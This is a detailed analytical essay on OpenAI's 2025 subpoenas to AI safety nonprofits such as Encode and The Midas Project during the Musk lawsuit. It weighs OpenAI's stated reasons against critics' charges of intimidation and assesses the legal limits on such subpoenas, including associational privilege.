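OpenAI had a few partial defenders. Ray Seilie, a litigator, pointed out that it had asked the groups for documents but not for depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath. This is a sign of restraint, especially since OpenAI was seeking sworn testimony from Musk and his fellow bidders at the time. A company that wanted to exhaust a three-person organisation might have demanded depositions too. But searching through every document about OpenAI's governance could take The Midas Project's only employee much longer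 than a day of questioning.

The journalist Timothy Lee described the subpoenas as "scorched-earth" tactics, a description that Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called "extremely hyperbolic". Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought OpenAI had overreached but thanked it for "using courts like a civilized institution". He wrote that when OpenAI and xAI investigate each other through human courts, they expose themselves to human legal criticism, and he preferred this to intimidation and gossip-gathering with the help of AI.

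Critch's argument is partly persuasive here. The requests were in writing and signed by lawyers, and the recipients could object to them. Kwon could publish them, so outsiders could check his description against the text. They could have checked much less if OpenAI had used a private investigator. But readers could also see how far the requests went beyond Musk.

### The case for knowing who pays

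The public has an interest in knowing whether a competitor is funding an advocacy group. Officials, journalists and potential signers of a petition about a company's charitable duties will want to know if the company's rival paid for it. Readers who can't check the petition's arguments themselves often rely on the group's independence, though the arguments may be just as good either way. Musk also had a large financial motive to oppose OpenAI. In its May letter, OpenAI noted that he had raised more than $12 billion for xAI and was reportedly seeking new investment at a $120 billion valuation.

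Courts already recognise a limited form of this principle, since the declaration in Encode's brief was there to tell the judge who had paid for the brief. Undisclosed funding is also a legitimate concern. Gizmodo, in an article that mocked OpenAI's suspicions, conceded that rich rivals could be paying nonprofits to criticise the company.

OpenAI later hid its own funding of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California child-safety campaign, according to a San Francisco Standard report summarised by Dellinger (2026) in *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Some of the people involved had not known where the money came from, and the leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out. The episode strengthens the argument for disclosure but makes OpenAI a poor advocate for it. Disclosure rules would also normally apply to everyone, whereas OpenAI's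 subpoenas went only to its opponents.

### Which requests this explains

OpenAI's case works well for the requests to Calvin that were limited to Musk. If Musk had helped found Encode, given it money or been involved in the August open letter, that could have been evidence of the campaign OpenAI alleged. Thezvi, one of the company's harshest critics on this subject, did not fault it for asking about donations from Musk and could see why it asked about the letter. The requests about Zuckerberg and the February bid also broadly make sense, given the reports that Musk had tried to recruit him. Including FLI is harder to justify unless OpenAI had reason to think Musk was working through it.

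OpenAI's request that Encode identify all its funders is also partly defensible, because asking only about Musk would have missed any money he routed through an intermediary. But OpenAI could have limited the request to large donations, or to those made after Musk sued.

The best defence of the governance request is similar. People coordinating a secret campaign might avoid mentioning Musk in writing, so a search for his name could miss the important messages. But this reasoning would justify collecting any critic's entire correspondence about OpenAI on the grounds that none of it mentioned Musk.

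OpenAI's case is weakest on the requests about AI safety legislation. Kwon said the company had long been asking who funded Encode's work on SB 53. That might explain a question about funding, but not a request for all communications about the bill, or the request to LASST about SB 1047. It would also have been odd for Musk and Zuckerberg to use a law on large AI developers in general against OpenAI, since both run companies that build large models.

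### OpenAI's later statements

OpenAI does not appear to have apologised for the subpoenas or announced any change of practice by December 2026. By contrast, when it faced a backlash in 2024 over agreements that threatened departing employees' equity if they criticised the company, it moved quickly to correct them. Joshua Achiam recalled that episode in his post about Calvin and wrote that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it ever even seemed "to put the little guy in our crosshairs". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought there was enough public material to fight him with.

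OpenAI kept looking for rivals behind its critics. In early 2026 Alexander Oldham, from the East Bay, dropped two California ballot measures that would have created state bodies to hold AI companies to their commitments. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), he dropped them after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior employee at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Oldham said he had written the measures himself, with legal help from chatbots. The family connection is not evidence that Anthropic was behind the measures, though voters might well have wanted to know about it.

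On 6 April 2026, weeks before the Musk trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). According to a news story carried by ArcaMax, Kwon cited a New Yorker report, published the same day, that Musk had hired investigators to compile opposition research on Altman, including by tracking his flights. Lehane accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against OpenAI. If the New Yorker's report is right, OpenAI had good grounds to suspect Musk of secretly working against it, though hiring investigators is very different from funding a charity.

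OpenAI was still making the broader accusation in November 2026. On its web page *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, OpenAI alleges a smear campaign by Musk "and his intermediaries" and says there is evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. The page does not mention the subpoenas or name any advocacy group as part of the campaign. If OpenAI had found that Musk was funding one of its nonprofit critics and was free to reveal it, this page would have been an obvious place to do so.

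## The critics' case: intimidation, a fishing expedition or careless lawyering

OpenAI's critics thought the subpoenas were improper, but for different reasons. Some thought the company wanted to frighten them. Others thought it was using Musk's lawsuit to find out what its opponents were doing. Many also complained that a small group has to find a lawyer whatever OpenAI's motive was. People often made several of these accusations in the same post, though the evidence for them differs. Anyone can read what OpenAI asked Calvin for, and hiring a lawyer is expensive, but only OpenAI knows its motive.

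### Did OpenAI mean to frighten people?

In posts that thezvi reproduces, Calvin wrote that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He accepted that the narrower subpoena to Encode might have been in good faith, so his accusation depends on what OpenAI added: a second subpoena in his own name, delivered to his home, and the request about SB 53.

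The second subpoena is fairly weak evidence. Lawyers can have an ordinary reason to subpoena an employee as well as an organisation, since the employee's own phone may hold messages that the organisation can't hand over. The SB 53 request is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI didn't need it for its dispute with Musk and sent it to somebody who was campaigning for a bill that OpenAI wanted to change.

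The subpoenas frightened people. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you". In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore quotes Tyler Johnston, who found it "a bit scary" that the company had his address. But the article describes no threat beyond the demand for documents, and a subpoena can be frightening even when its sender only wants evidence.

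Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, that OpenAI meant to silence its critics and "dissuade other nonprofits from doing the same". OpenAI had not subpoenaed his group, but it works in the same field as those that were subpoenaed, and he had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's decision.

Some critics blamed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who has long had a reputation for rough political tactics. Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* quotes a talk Lehane once gave at Amherst College. He said that people who attack you should face "some type of price", at least by having the public learn who they are, why they are doing it and how they stand to benefit. When his interviewer suggested that this meant fighting back and making it hurt, Lehane agreed.

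OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, is in charge of discovery, and nobody has produced evidence that he chose the subpoena recipients. But the company's legal and policy work were connected. Ann O'Leary, who had defended the subpoenas to the press as OpenAI's lawyer, later joined the company as vice president of global policy.

Lehane's talk also shows that a company can sincerely search for hidden sponsors and try to intimidate critics at the same time. In his account, exposing who is behind an attack is itself a way to punish the attackers. OpenAI could have both believed that Musk was funding these groups and wanted the subpoenas to hurt them.

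### Was it a fishing expedition?

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that the subpoena was "clearly a fishing expedition", meaning a broad demand made in the hope that something useful will turn up. She thought OpenAI was trying to work out the foundation's strategy on the restructuring.

That information would have been useful to OpenAI, which was negotiating with California's attorney general. The foundation wanted the attorney general to put the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit under independent oversight, and it was questioning how much of the new company the nonprofit would receive. The foundation's drafts and correspondence would have helped OpenAI prepare for these arguments, even if none of the documents mentioned Musk. Bell's account would also explain why OpenAI sent the subpoena even though the foundation had already told it in person that the foundation had no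 relationship with him.

Johnston was less sure what OpenAI was after. He wrote that "maybe" it wanted to map out whom it needed to buy off, or "maybe" to bury his group in paperwork while the attorneys general decided on the restructuring. OpenAI would have wanted the documents for the first purpose, but it would hardly have mattered for the second whether Johnston found any.

He told Field that he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk. OpenAI could have looked up The Midas Project's tax filing, he said, and seen that it brought in less than $75,000 in 2024, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty" if he was funding it. The argument is reasonable, but the 2024 figure couldn't show who paid for the group's work in 2025, when it compiled the OpenAI Files and organised its open letter.

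Johnston also complained about OpenAI's "listening sessions", which the company had publicised as a way to hear civil society's views on the restructuring. Many of the groups involved then joined The Midas Project's open letter, and he wrote that OpenAI responded by sending "legal demands about it". OpenAI's governance request covered much more than Musk's part in the letter, though the company could say that was all it was interested in.

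Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was worried about Calvin's sources. He pointed out that OpenAI had demanded private messages about a whistleblower bill while legislators were still debating it, and that some of those messages involved former OpenAI employees. Thezvi thought that current employees had probably talked to Encode too. Nanda works for one of OpenAI's competitors, but his objection is sound, because even if OpenAI was only looking for links to Musk, it would also have learned which of its own people were talking to its critics.

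OpenAI seems to have let the matter drop when Encode objected, which makes the fishing explanation less convincing. If it had badly wanted Encode's documents, it would probably have persisted. The magistrate judge's ruling in August may have discouraged OpenAI, or the company may never have expected to get most of what it asked for. The subpoena's wording shows that OpenAI asked for much more than it needed to investigate Musk, but not how much it wanted to read the extra material.

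### A tax on criticism

Michael Page thought the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation. He considered a fishing expedition less bad, but wrote that either way the result was "an effective tax on criticism" of OpenAI, because lawyers cost money.

James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, made a similar argument to Field. He said the groups would have to search their records extensively and write detailed responses, and that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost just as much. In his view, OpenAI's approach might be appropriate in litigation between two huge companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He suggested OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

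This accusation is the easiest to defend because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI was thinking. But even a justified subpoena burdens its recipient, so the critics also have to show that OpenAI could have got what it legitimately needed with less burden. They have a good case, since a signed statement from each group about its dealings with Musk would have taken very little effort. OpenAI might not have believed the statements, but it could then have followed up with the groups that gave it a reason for doubt.

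Many of the nonprofit leaders whom Zeff contacted that October would talk only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. But his article wasn't only about the subpoenas. In the same week David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that suited it, so some of those leaders may have been worried about the government. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among several things that unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders about OpenAI's new structure.

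Samuel Hammond, a technology policy analyst, thought the imbalance would get worse. He argued that OpenAI should meet a higher standard than other litigants because it would soon have exclusive access to large numbers of AI agents that could do legal work. If such agents make legal demands cheap to draft, a company could send many more, while recipients would still have to pay to respond.

### Page's argument from the list of recipients

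Page also disputed Jason Kwon's claim that Encode had exposed itself to "standard legal processes" by entering the Musk case. He replied that Encode was not a party, that nonprofits often file amicus briefs on questions of public policy, and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, next, since she had filed an amicus brief in the same case.

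Kwon's explanation also didn't cover LASST, The Midas Project or Ekō, which had filed nothing. Since all four groups had campaigned against the restructuring, Page concluded that the lawsuit was a "red herring" and that OpenAI had targeted its critics. As far as he could tell, OpenAI's only evidence linking the groups to Musk was their view that the restructuring was against the public interest, which people can hold without ulterior motives. He added that all four had publicly criticised Musk.

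Page wrote before all seven recipients were known. Of the other three, the San Francisco Foundation and CANI fit his pattern well, but FLI fits OpenAI's explanation better. As Lapowsky notes, Musk had given FLI money, so OpenAI had a more direct reason to ask it about him.

OpenAI might have taken an interest in campaigners such as LASST even without suspecting Musk's involvement. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, had been a partner at a major trial law firm, and the group had spent much of the year making submissions to the two attorneys general. He credited outside advocacy with giving the officials the courage to confront a much richer opponent in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded a week after the restructuring. He was praising his own side, but the officials did win concessions that were not in OpenAI's original plan.

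However, OpenAI did not subpoena every group that opposed the restructuring. *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes Public Citizen, a large consumer group that had objected as early as September 2024. Neither Public Citizen nor the former employees who tried to file a brief in Musk's case are among the known recipients, although some recipients may not have come forward. The post also lists Meta, so OpenAI was right that at least one competitor besides Musk wanted to stop the restructuring.

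OpenAI can fairly reply to Page that it was investigating the campaign itself. An honest investigation could have produced the same list of subpoena recipients as an attempt to scare off critics. Page's argument therefore refutes Kwon's first explanation, that Encode invited a subpoena by filing a brief, but not his second, broader one.

OpenAI still needed some reason to suspect these groups in particular. The only one Kwon gave for The Midas Project, apart from its opposition to the restructuring, was that it was "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. According to Landymore, Johnston replied that the group had existed for 19 months, which would put its start in about March 2024. That was just after Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon's chronology may be literally right. But the timing fits poorly with the idea that Musk set up the group to fight the restructuring, because it would have started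 about five months before he filed the federal case and nine months before OpenAI published the plan that the group went on to oppose.

Johnston also said that his group had never taken money from Musk or spoken to him, and that it had described him as running xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". A secret sponsor seems unlikely to tolerate criticism this harsh from an organisation with one employee, though he might accept some for the sake of appearances.

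### Criticism from current and former insiders

Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, wrote that he was criticising the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He worried that OpenAI could become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" through "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback". He presented his post as pushback, but did not accuse anyone of planning to intimidate Calvin.

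Helen Toner was harsher. She had resigned from OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, so she was hardly neutral, but she praised some of the company's safety work before criticising the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad that Calvin had spoken up, because he suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what was going on.

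None of the three claimed to know how OpenAI had decided on the subpoenas, but if Adler was right, probably only a few people made the decision. That fits other accounts of the company. One AI safety leader told Zeff that OpenAI's government affairs team and its researchers were growing apart. A former employee told Lapowsky that during the fight over SB 1047 the policy team had been "just like a bulldog", attacking bills that other staff supported.

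Achiam and Johnston both compared the subpoenas to the 2024 scandal over OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements with departing employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had brought those agreements to public attention. Johnston wrote that OpenAI had once tried to silence its own employees "with similar tactics" and was now moving on to charities.

The comparison is only partly fair. The purpose of a nondisparagement agreement is clear because it forbids criticism. A subpoena demands documents but leaves the recipient free to complain about it, as Calvin and Johnston both did at length. Both make criticism more expensive for people with much less money than OpenAI.

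Achiam, who called Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic", was making a different comparison, about how quickly OpenAI had put things right in 2024.

### Bad lawyers or a bad decision?

Timothy Lee, the journalist who had called the subpoenas "scorched-earth" tactics, also offered the critics' most charitable explanation. He said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. But he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired lawyers who always work like this and hadn't supervised them closely, rather than deciding to harass its critics. A publication had once asked him to sign a freelance contract promising to pay its legal bills if anyone sued over his article. When he objected, it seemed that the publication's lawyers had suggested the clause and nobody had questioned it.

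Lee didn't think this excused OpenAI. "If you hire a bulldog lawyer and he mauls someone, that's on you," he wrote. Thezvi agreed that lawyers often escalate when nobody is watching, but argued that after the nondisparagement agreements OpenAI should have been watching its lawyers.

There is some evidence for Lee's explanation. The subpoenas shared much of their wording, and lawyers habitually ask for "all documents." OpenAI has also made very broad demands in a case unrelated to its restructuring. Lapowsky reports that when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued over ChatGPT's role in his death, OpenAI requested the extended family's mental health records and the guest lists from his memorial service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, believes the company wanted to make the lawsuit "hell" for them. OpenAI might have used the same approach against anyone, which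 would make the subpoenas less of a plot against AI safety groups but no less aggressive.

Carelessness doesn't explain the requests about legislation very well, because they weren't boilerplate. Whoever wrote them had to know that Encode was working on SB 53 and that LASST should get questions about SB 1047 and AB 501 instead. An outside lawyer could have found this out and added the questions without consulting anyone at OpenAI.

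Thezvi wrote that the episode would not have seemed such a big deal if Kwon had admitted that the lawyers had gone too far and apologised. Instead, Kwon defended the requests as routine. Like Lee, he thought the lawyers had asked for so much because that is how such lawyers work, but he saw nothing wrong with it.

Kwon's defence of the requests meant that, from 10 October, OpenAI could no longer say they didn't reflect its views. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders approved the wording in advance. Kwon may have first read the requests after Calvin complained about them, and companies in the middle of a lawsuit seldom admit that their lawyers overreached.

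OpenAI also had an earlier chance to review what its lawyers were doing, when the San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but it then served FLI with another broad subpoena.

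## Whether the law entitled OpenAI to the documents

To rule on the subpoenas, a judge would have compared each request with the claims in Musk's lawsuit, weighed the burden of answering it, and considered whether the answer would expose political activity that the First Amendment protects. The judge would not have needed to decide whether OpenAI wanted to intimidate anyone. No judge is known to have done this analysis for any of the nonprofits, so any view of how one would have ruled is a prediction based on the rules and on rulings in similar cases.

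### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery, and courts apply those limits to subpoenas as well as to requests between the parties. A party can obtain material that is not privileged, is relevant to a claim or defence, and is proportional to the needs of the case.

The relevance test is easy to pass. A document does not have to prove anything by itself or be admissible at trial, but it must bear on a claim or defence that somebody has made. Until a 2015 amendment removed the option, a judge with good reason could open discovery to the whole "subject matter" of a lawsuit. The change matters here because OpenAI wanted to know about things outside its dispute with Musk, such as whether investors in other competitors were paying its critics.

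To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. *Musk v. Altman* was an important case about a huge sum, so OpenAI could justify very expensive discovery from Musk, though making a bystander with one employee do the same work is harder to justify.

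Rule 26 also requires judges to limit discovery when the material is available from a more convenient, cheaper or less burdensome source. Meta used this argument when OpenAI asked the court to make Meta hand over documents about the takeover bid. According to Quartz, Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk "rather than imposing that burden on non-party Meta", and that anything Musk did not have was irrelevant. The second claim is too broad, because one person's note of a phone call may be the only written record of it. But the first is a standard objection, and it would be more convincing from a three-person nonprofit than from Meta.

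### What a lawyer owes a nonparty

Rule 45 gives nonparties some extra protection. It requires the "party or attorney responsible for issuing and serving a subpoena" to avoid burdening them unduly, a provision the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted in a dispute over subpoenas to several of Musk's advisers at Twitter. If the burden is still undue, the court must quash or modify the subpoena. Courts often choose to modify, and a judge would probably have cut some of the nine requests to Calvin and narrowed others instead of quashing the whole subpoena.

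The rule also requires courts to penalise lawyers or parties who neglect this duty, and the penalty can include the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees. In practice, judges are reluctant to find a breach. In the most useful precedent, *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit upheld a refusal to impose sanctions over a subpoena to a women's rights nonprofit that was not a party to the case. The court said that an overbroad subpoena can be grounds for sanctions, but that overbreadth sometimes results from normal advocacy. Bad faith or an improper purpose would make sanctions more likely.

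This gives some support to Jason Kwon's argument that "all documents" is merely opening language, because a lawyer can ask for too much and negotiate down without being punished. But the lack of a penalty for the lawyer doesn't entitle the client to the documents.

*Legal Voice* was more favourable to nonprofits on costs. The Ninth Circuit held that when a judge orders a nonparty to comply over its objection, the judge must protect it from significant expense, and that $20,000 was significant. This protection applies only after an objection and a court order, so an organisation that complies without objecting pays for its own search.

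Any dispute might also have begun far from Oakland. Under Rule 45, motions about a subpoena go to the federal court for the district where the recipient has to comply. The place of compliance must normally be within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business, which for Tyler Johnston would ordinarily mean Oklahoma. The local court can transfer the dispute to the judge in the main case only if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional. OpenAI might therefore have had to defend nearly identical requests before several judges, who could have ruled differently.

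### Associational privilege

Associational privilege comes from a 1958 Supreme Court case, *NAACP v. Alabama*. Alabama's attorney general was trying to drive the civil rights organisation out of the state and demanded the names and addresses of all its members there. When the NAACP refused, a state court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, reasoning that exposure would cause members to leave and discourage others from joining, and that the state had no interest strong enough to justify this.

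The Court applied the same idea to donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to report everyone who gave more than $5,000 in a year, and promised to keep the names confidential. Such a demand must be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest and narrowly tailored to it, though it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. California's requirement wasn't narrowly tailored, because it collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities to help investigate fraud at a few of them.

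Both cases were about governments, and OpenAI is a company. The First Amendment doesn't stop one private organisation from asking another for its donor list. But a subpoena is binding only because a court will enforce it, and courts have treated an order to produce documents as an act of government. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, took this view in *Grandbouche v. Clancy* (1987). It told trial judges to consider how relevant the information is, how much the requesting party needs it, whether it is available elsewhere, and what kind of information it is.

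The leading case for a dispute in California is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Two couples challenging Proposition 8, the state's ban on same-sex marriage, asked the measure's official sponsors for their internal campaign communications. The Ninth Circuit blocked the request and set out a two-step procedure.

The group resisting disclosure must make an initial showing that disclosure would lead to harassment, the loss of members or some other consequence that would objectively discourage people from associating. If it succeeds, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant (a stricter test than Rule 26's), that the request is carefully tailored to avoid unnecessary interference with protected activity, and that the information is not otherwise available.

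The court limited its holding in *Perry* to private communications about strategy and messages among the core group of people who ran the campaign. The holding did not cover what the campaign had sent to the public. In a second decision later that year, the court added that a core group could include people from more than one organisation. That would help groups such as Encode and The Midas Project, which had worked on an open letter together.

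### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on donor subpoenas

The law has since moved further in the nonprofits' favour, though too late for them to use it against OpenAI. On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, which concerned a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general to a religious organisation that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. He had asked for 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of nearly all its donors. His office had received no complaints about the group from the public.

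First Choice sued in federal court. The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that the group hadn't suffered an injury because no judge had yet ordered it to hand anything over. All nine justices disagreed. They held that a demand for private donor information causes harm from the moment an official makes it until he drops it, even if no court ever enforces it.

Two of the attorney general's failed arguments resemble points that OpenAI made or could have made. He said that his subpoena was open to negotiation, much as Kwon said of the request for "all documents". The Court answered that he had committed himself to a position when he issued the subpoena, even if he was free to narrow it later. He also said that a court order would keep the names confidential. The justices replied that donors could reasonably fear disclosure to the official himself, who had been publicly hostile to groups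 like First Choice. A donor to The Midas Project might similarly worry more about OpenAI learning their name than about the public learning it.

However, the Court ruled only on whether First Choice could bring its case, not on whether the subpoena was lawful. First Choice had sued under a federal statute that applies to people who use state power. The statute normally doesn't cover a company defending itself in a private lawsuit, so Encode could not simply have sued OpenAI the same way. But in a dispute under *Perry*, the decision would make the first step easier, because a judge would have less reason to doubt that a demand for donors' names discourages donations.

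### Requests about contacts with Musk

In its narrowest requests, OpenAI asked whether Musk had helped found a group, funded it, or taken part in its campaigns against OpenAI. These requests probably had the best chance in court, but they were still open to challenge.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how whether Musk had funded nonprofits to attack OpenAI would be relevant to the lawsuit, particularly when the links looked so speculative. He has a point about the counterclaims, which centre on Musk's takeover bid. Evidence that Musk had also given money to Encode would not directly show that the bid was insincere.

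OpenAI would answer that the bid was only one part of the campaign it had alleged. Secret payments to the company's critics could help show what Musk intended, and a judge deciding only whether the evidence might be relevant could well accept that argument. Grimmelmann's doubt is partly compatible with Michael Page's concession that OpenAI could ask narrow, well-founded questions, because Grimmelmann stressed how little evidence OpenAI seemed to have.

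A judge would probably have enforced these requests in a limited form, mainly because they were easy to answer. A group with no connection to Musk could say so after a short search. Associational privilege would also have been a weak objection, because saying whether Musk, a party to the case, gave money reveals nothing about a group's other supporters.

A judge might still have told OpenAI to try Musk first. His foundation has to list its grants in public tax filings, and he was already required to produce relevant documents in the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that he was resisting its requests, and that money passed through an intermediary would not appear in those filings.

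The request for Calvin's communications with FLI would have been harder to defend because it was not limited to Musk. Discussions between two advocacy groups about how to oppose a corporate restructuring are close to the communications the Ninth Circuit protected in *Perry*. A sensible judge would have limited the request to messages involving Musk or someone acting for him.

### The July and August rulings on the bid

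The court handling Musk's lawsuit ruled on one subject the subpoenas covered, the takeover bid. Its view changed over the summer of 2025.

The judge had split the case into phases, and on 9 July the court allowed discovery about the bid in the first phase. According to a later OpenAI filing quoted by Quartz, the court wrote in its order that this was relevant because the bid "may be inconsistent with Plaintiffs' phase 1 theories of liability". Presumably the inconsistency was that Musk had offered to buy OpenAI's assets himself, yet was arguing that they belonged to a charitable purpose and that the company was wrong to move them into a business.

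At this stage the court was allowing both sides fairly broad discovery. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that in the same week Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the board's brief removal of Sam Altman, because they were relevant to Musk's claims.

OpenAI subpoenaed Meta on 18 June, and Meta objected on 2 July. The two companies discussed the objections four times without settling them, and in August OpenAI asked the court to compel Meta to comply. OpenAI wanted Meta's messages with Musk, its internal communications about any bid for OpenAI and, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*, Meta's documents on "any actual or potential restructuring or recapitalization of OpenAI".

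That August, the court announced that it was reconsidering its decision. Field reports that it did so because the judge had now seen "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". The reconsideration ended with the 29 August ruling that Koenig reported, in which the magistrate judge put off further discovery on the bid.

The reported dispute behind the ruling was between OpenAI, Musk and Meta, and none of the reports mentions a nonprofit. "Potential discovery" may have included subpoenas to other nonparties, or it may have meant the depositions that OpenAI wanted from Musk and his fellow bidders. Some people still read the ruling as a verdict on the nonprofits' subpoenas. Johnston took it as a sign that the court was sceptical of OpenAI's demands. Thezvi responded to Kwon's defence of the Encode subpoena by writing that the judge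 had "admonished" OpenAI for how far its attempts at discovery had gone.

The August decision still affected them. If OpenAI could not pursue its questions about the bid with the bidders themselves, it would have struggled to persuade a judge that it needed answers from Encode. But the magistrate judge had only postponed the discovery, so OpenAI might have returned to the subject in a later phase.

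The July order also gave little support to the rest of the subpoenas, even before the court reconsidered. It found the bid relevant because of a possible contradiction in Musk's own case. That had nothing to do with who else opposed the restructuring or who was paying them.

### Requests for every funder

OpenAI's demand for complete lists of funders shows why burden is only part of the test. The demand was easy to answer, but disclosing the lists may do lasting harm to a group whose donors expected privacy.

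One of the demand's two weaknesses was relevance, because most of the donors on any such list would have no connection to Musk. Ann O'Leary gave transparency as the main goal in her remarks in The Decoder. That may be a good reason for a disclosure law, but a litigant can use discovery only to get evidence for the case.

The other weakness in OpenAI's position was that the groups could claim associational privilege, which is strongest for lists of members and donors. Under *Perry*, they would first have needed some evidence of likely harm. First Choice supplied anonymous declarations from donors who said they would have been less willing to give if they had known that a hostile official might learn their names. An AI safety group might have found similar witnesses fairly easily, for instance among donors who work in the industry. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it needed the name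 of every small donor to find out whether Elon Musk had contributed.

X Corp., Musk's social media company, had recently run into the same problem when it sought a critic's donor records. It sued the watchdog Media Matters in 2023 over a report that major brands' advertisements had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. X asked for documents identifying the group's donors, and a trial judge in Texas ordered Media Matters to produce them. In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit suspended that order while Media Matters appealed, finding that the group was likely to show that the demand was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

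That decision was provisional, and courts in California, Washington and Oklahoma do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit. But X was in a better position than OpenAI in one respect, because it was suing Media Matters and the group's motives were at least arguably at issue. OpenAI was asking for the donors of organisations that nobody was suing. Grimmelmann also compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's litigation against nonprofits that had criticised X.

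A judge would probably have refused the request as OpenAI wrote it, but might have allowed a narrower one, such as a request for a list of large gifts since Musk's first lawsuit in 2024, shown only to OpenAI's outside lawyers. Under *Perry*, this kind of confidentiality can reduce the harm from disclosure but doesn't necessarily remove it. OpenAI would have had a stronger case for getting the list from a group that had refused to say whether it took Musk's money than from one that had already denied it.

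### Requests about OpenAI's governance

The governance requests were more closely related to Musk's lawsuit than the other requests, because the lawsuit centred on OpenAI's structure. But the issue was what OpenAI had promised and whether it had broken those promises. The San Francisco Foundation's opinion of the restructuring and Encode's drafts were not evidence of either.

The best evidence on governance was in OpenAI's own files. Law360's running coverage of the case, *Musk v. Altman et al*, reports that in September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to give Musk key planning documents about the restructuring. OpenAI had argued that the documents were protected because they could influence later takeover bids or investments by Microsoft. It was resisting disclosure of its plans while asking small nonprofits for everything they had written about them.

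The nonprofits may have had some facts that OpenAI lacked, because The Midas Project's confidential sources could have described events relevant to the lawsuit. But OpenAI already knew what its own board had done, and Musk was more likely to need such witnesses.

OpenAI made a similar demand of Meta, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's lawyers invented the governance request just for nonprofits. But Meta was a possible partner in a bid, so its papers on restructuring OpenAI might have concerned that bid, whereas a watchdog produces papers on the subject as part of its daily work. Those papers would include internal discussions of strategy, which *Perry* protects, and, in the case of Encode's general counsel, a great deal of legal advice. A recipient can withhold material covered by attorney-client privilege, but Rule 45 requires it to identify what it is withholding and why. For a request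 this broad, compiling that list could take longer than answering all the questions about Musk.

A ruling in favour of Amazon Watch, an environmental group, is the closest parallel. Chevron was suing Steven Donziger, an American lawyer who had won a multibillion-dollar judgment against it in Ecuador over oil pollution. The company accused him of fraud and racketeering, and named Amazon Watch as a co-conspirator without suing it. Chevron then subpoenaed the group's records about its campaign. In 2013 Nathanael Cousins, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, quashed the subpoena. He found that the subpoena was too broad and that Chevron had shown only that Amazon Watch had criticised the company severely.

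The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it came from the same federal district as Musk's case, and OpenAI's position was weaker than Chevron's. Amazon Watch had worked openly with the Ecuadorian plaintiffs' side, so Chevron could point to a relationship with the people it was suing. For most of the groups it subpoenaed, OpenAI has publicly cited only a shared opinion about the restructuring and the timing of their campaigns. FLI, which had received money from Musk, is the clearest exception.

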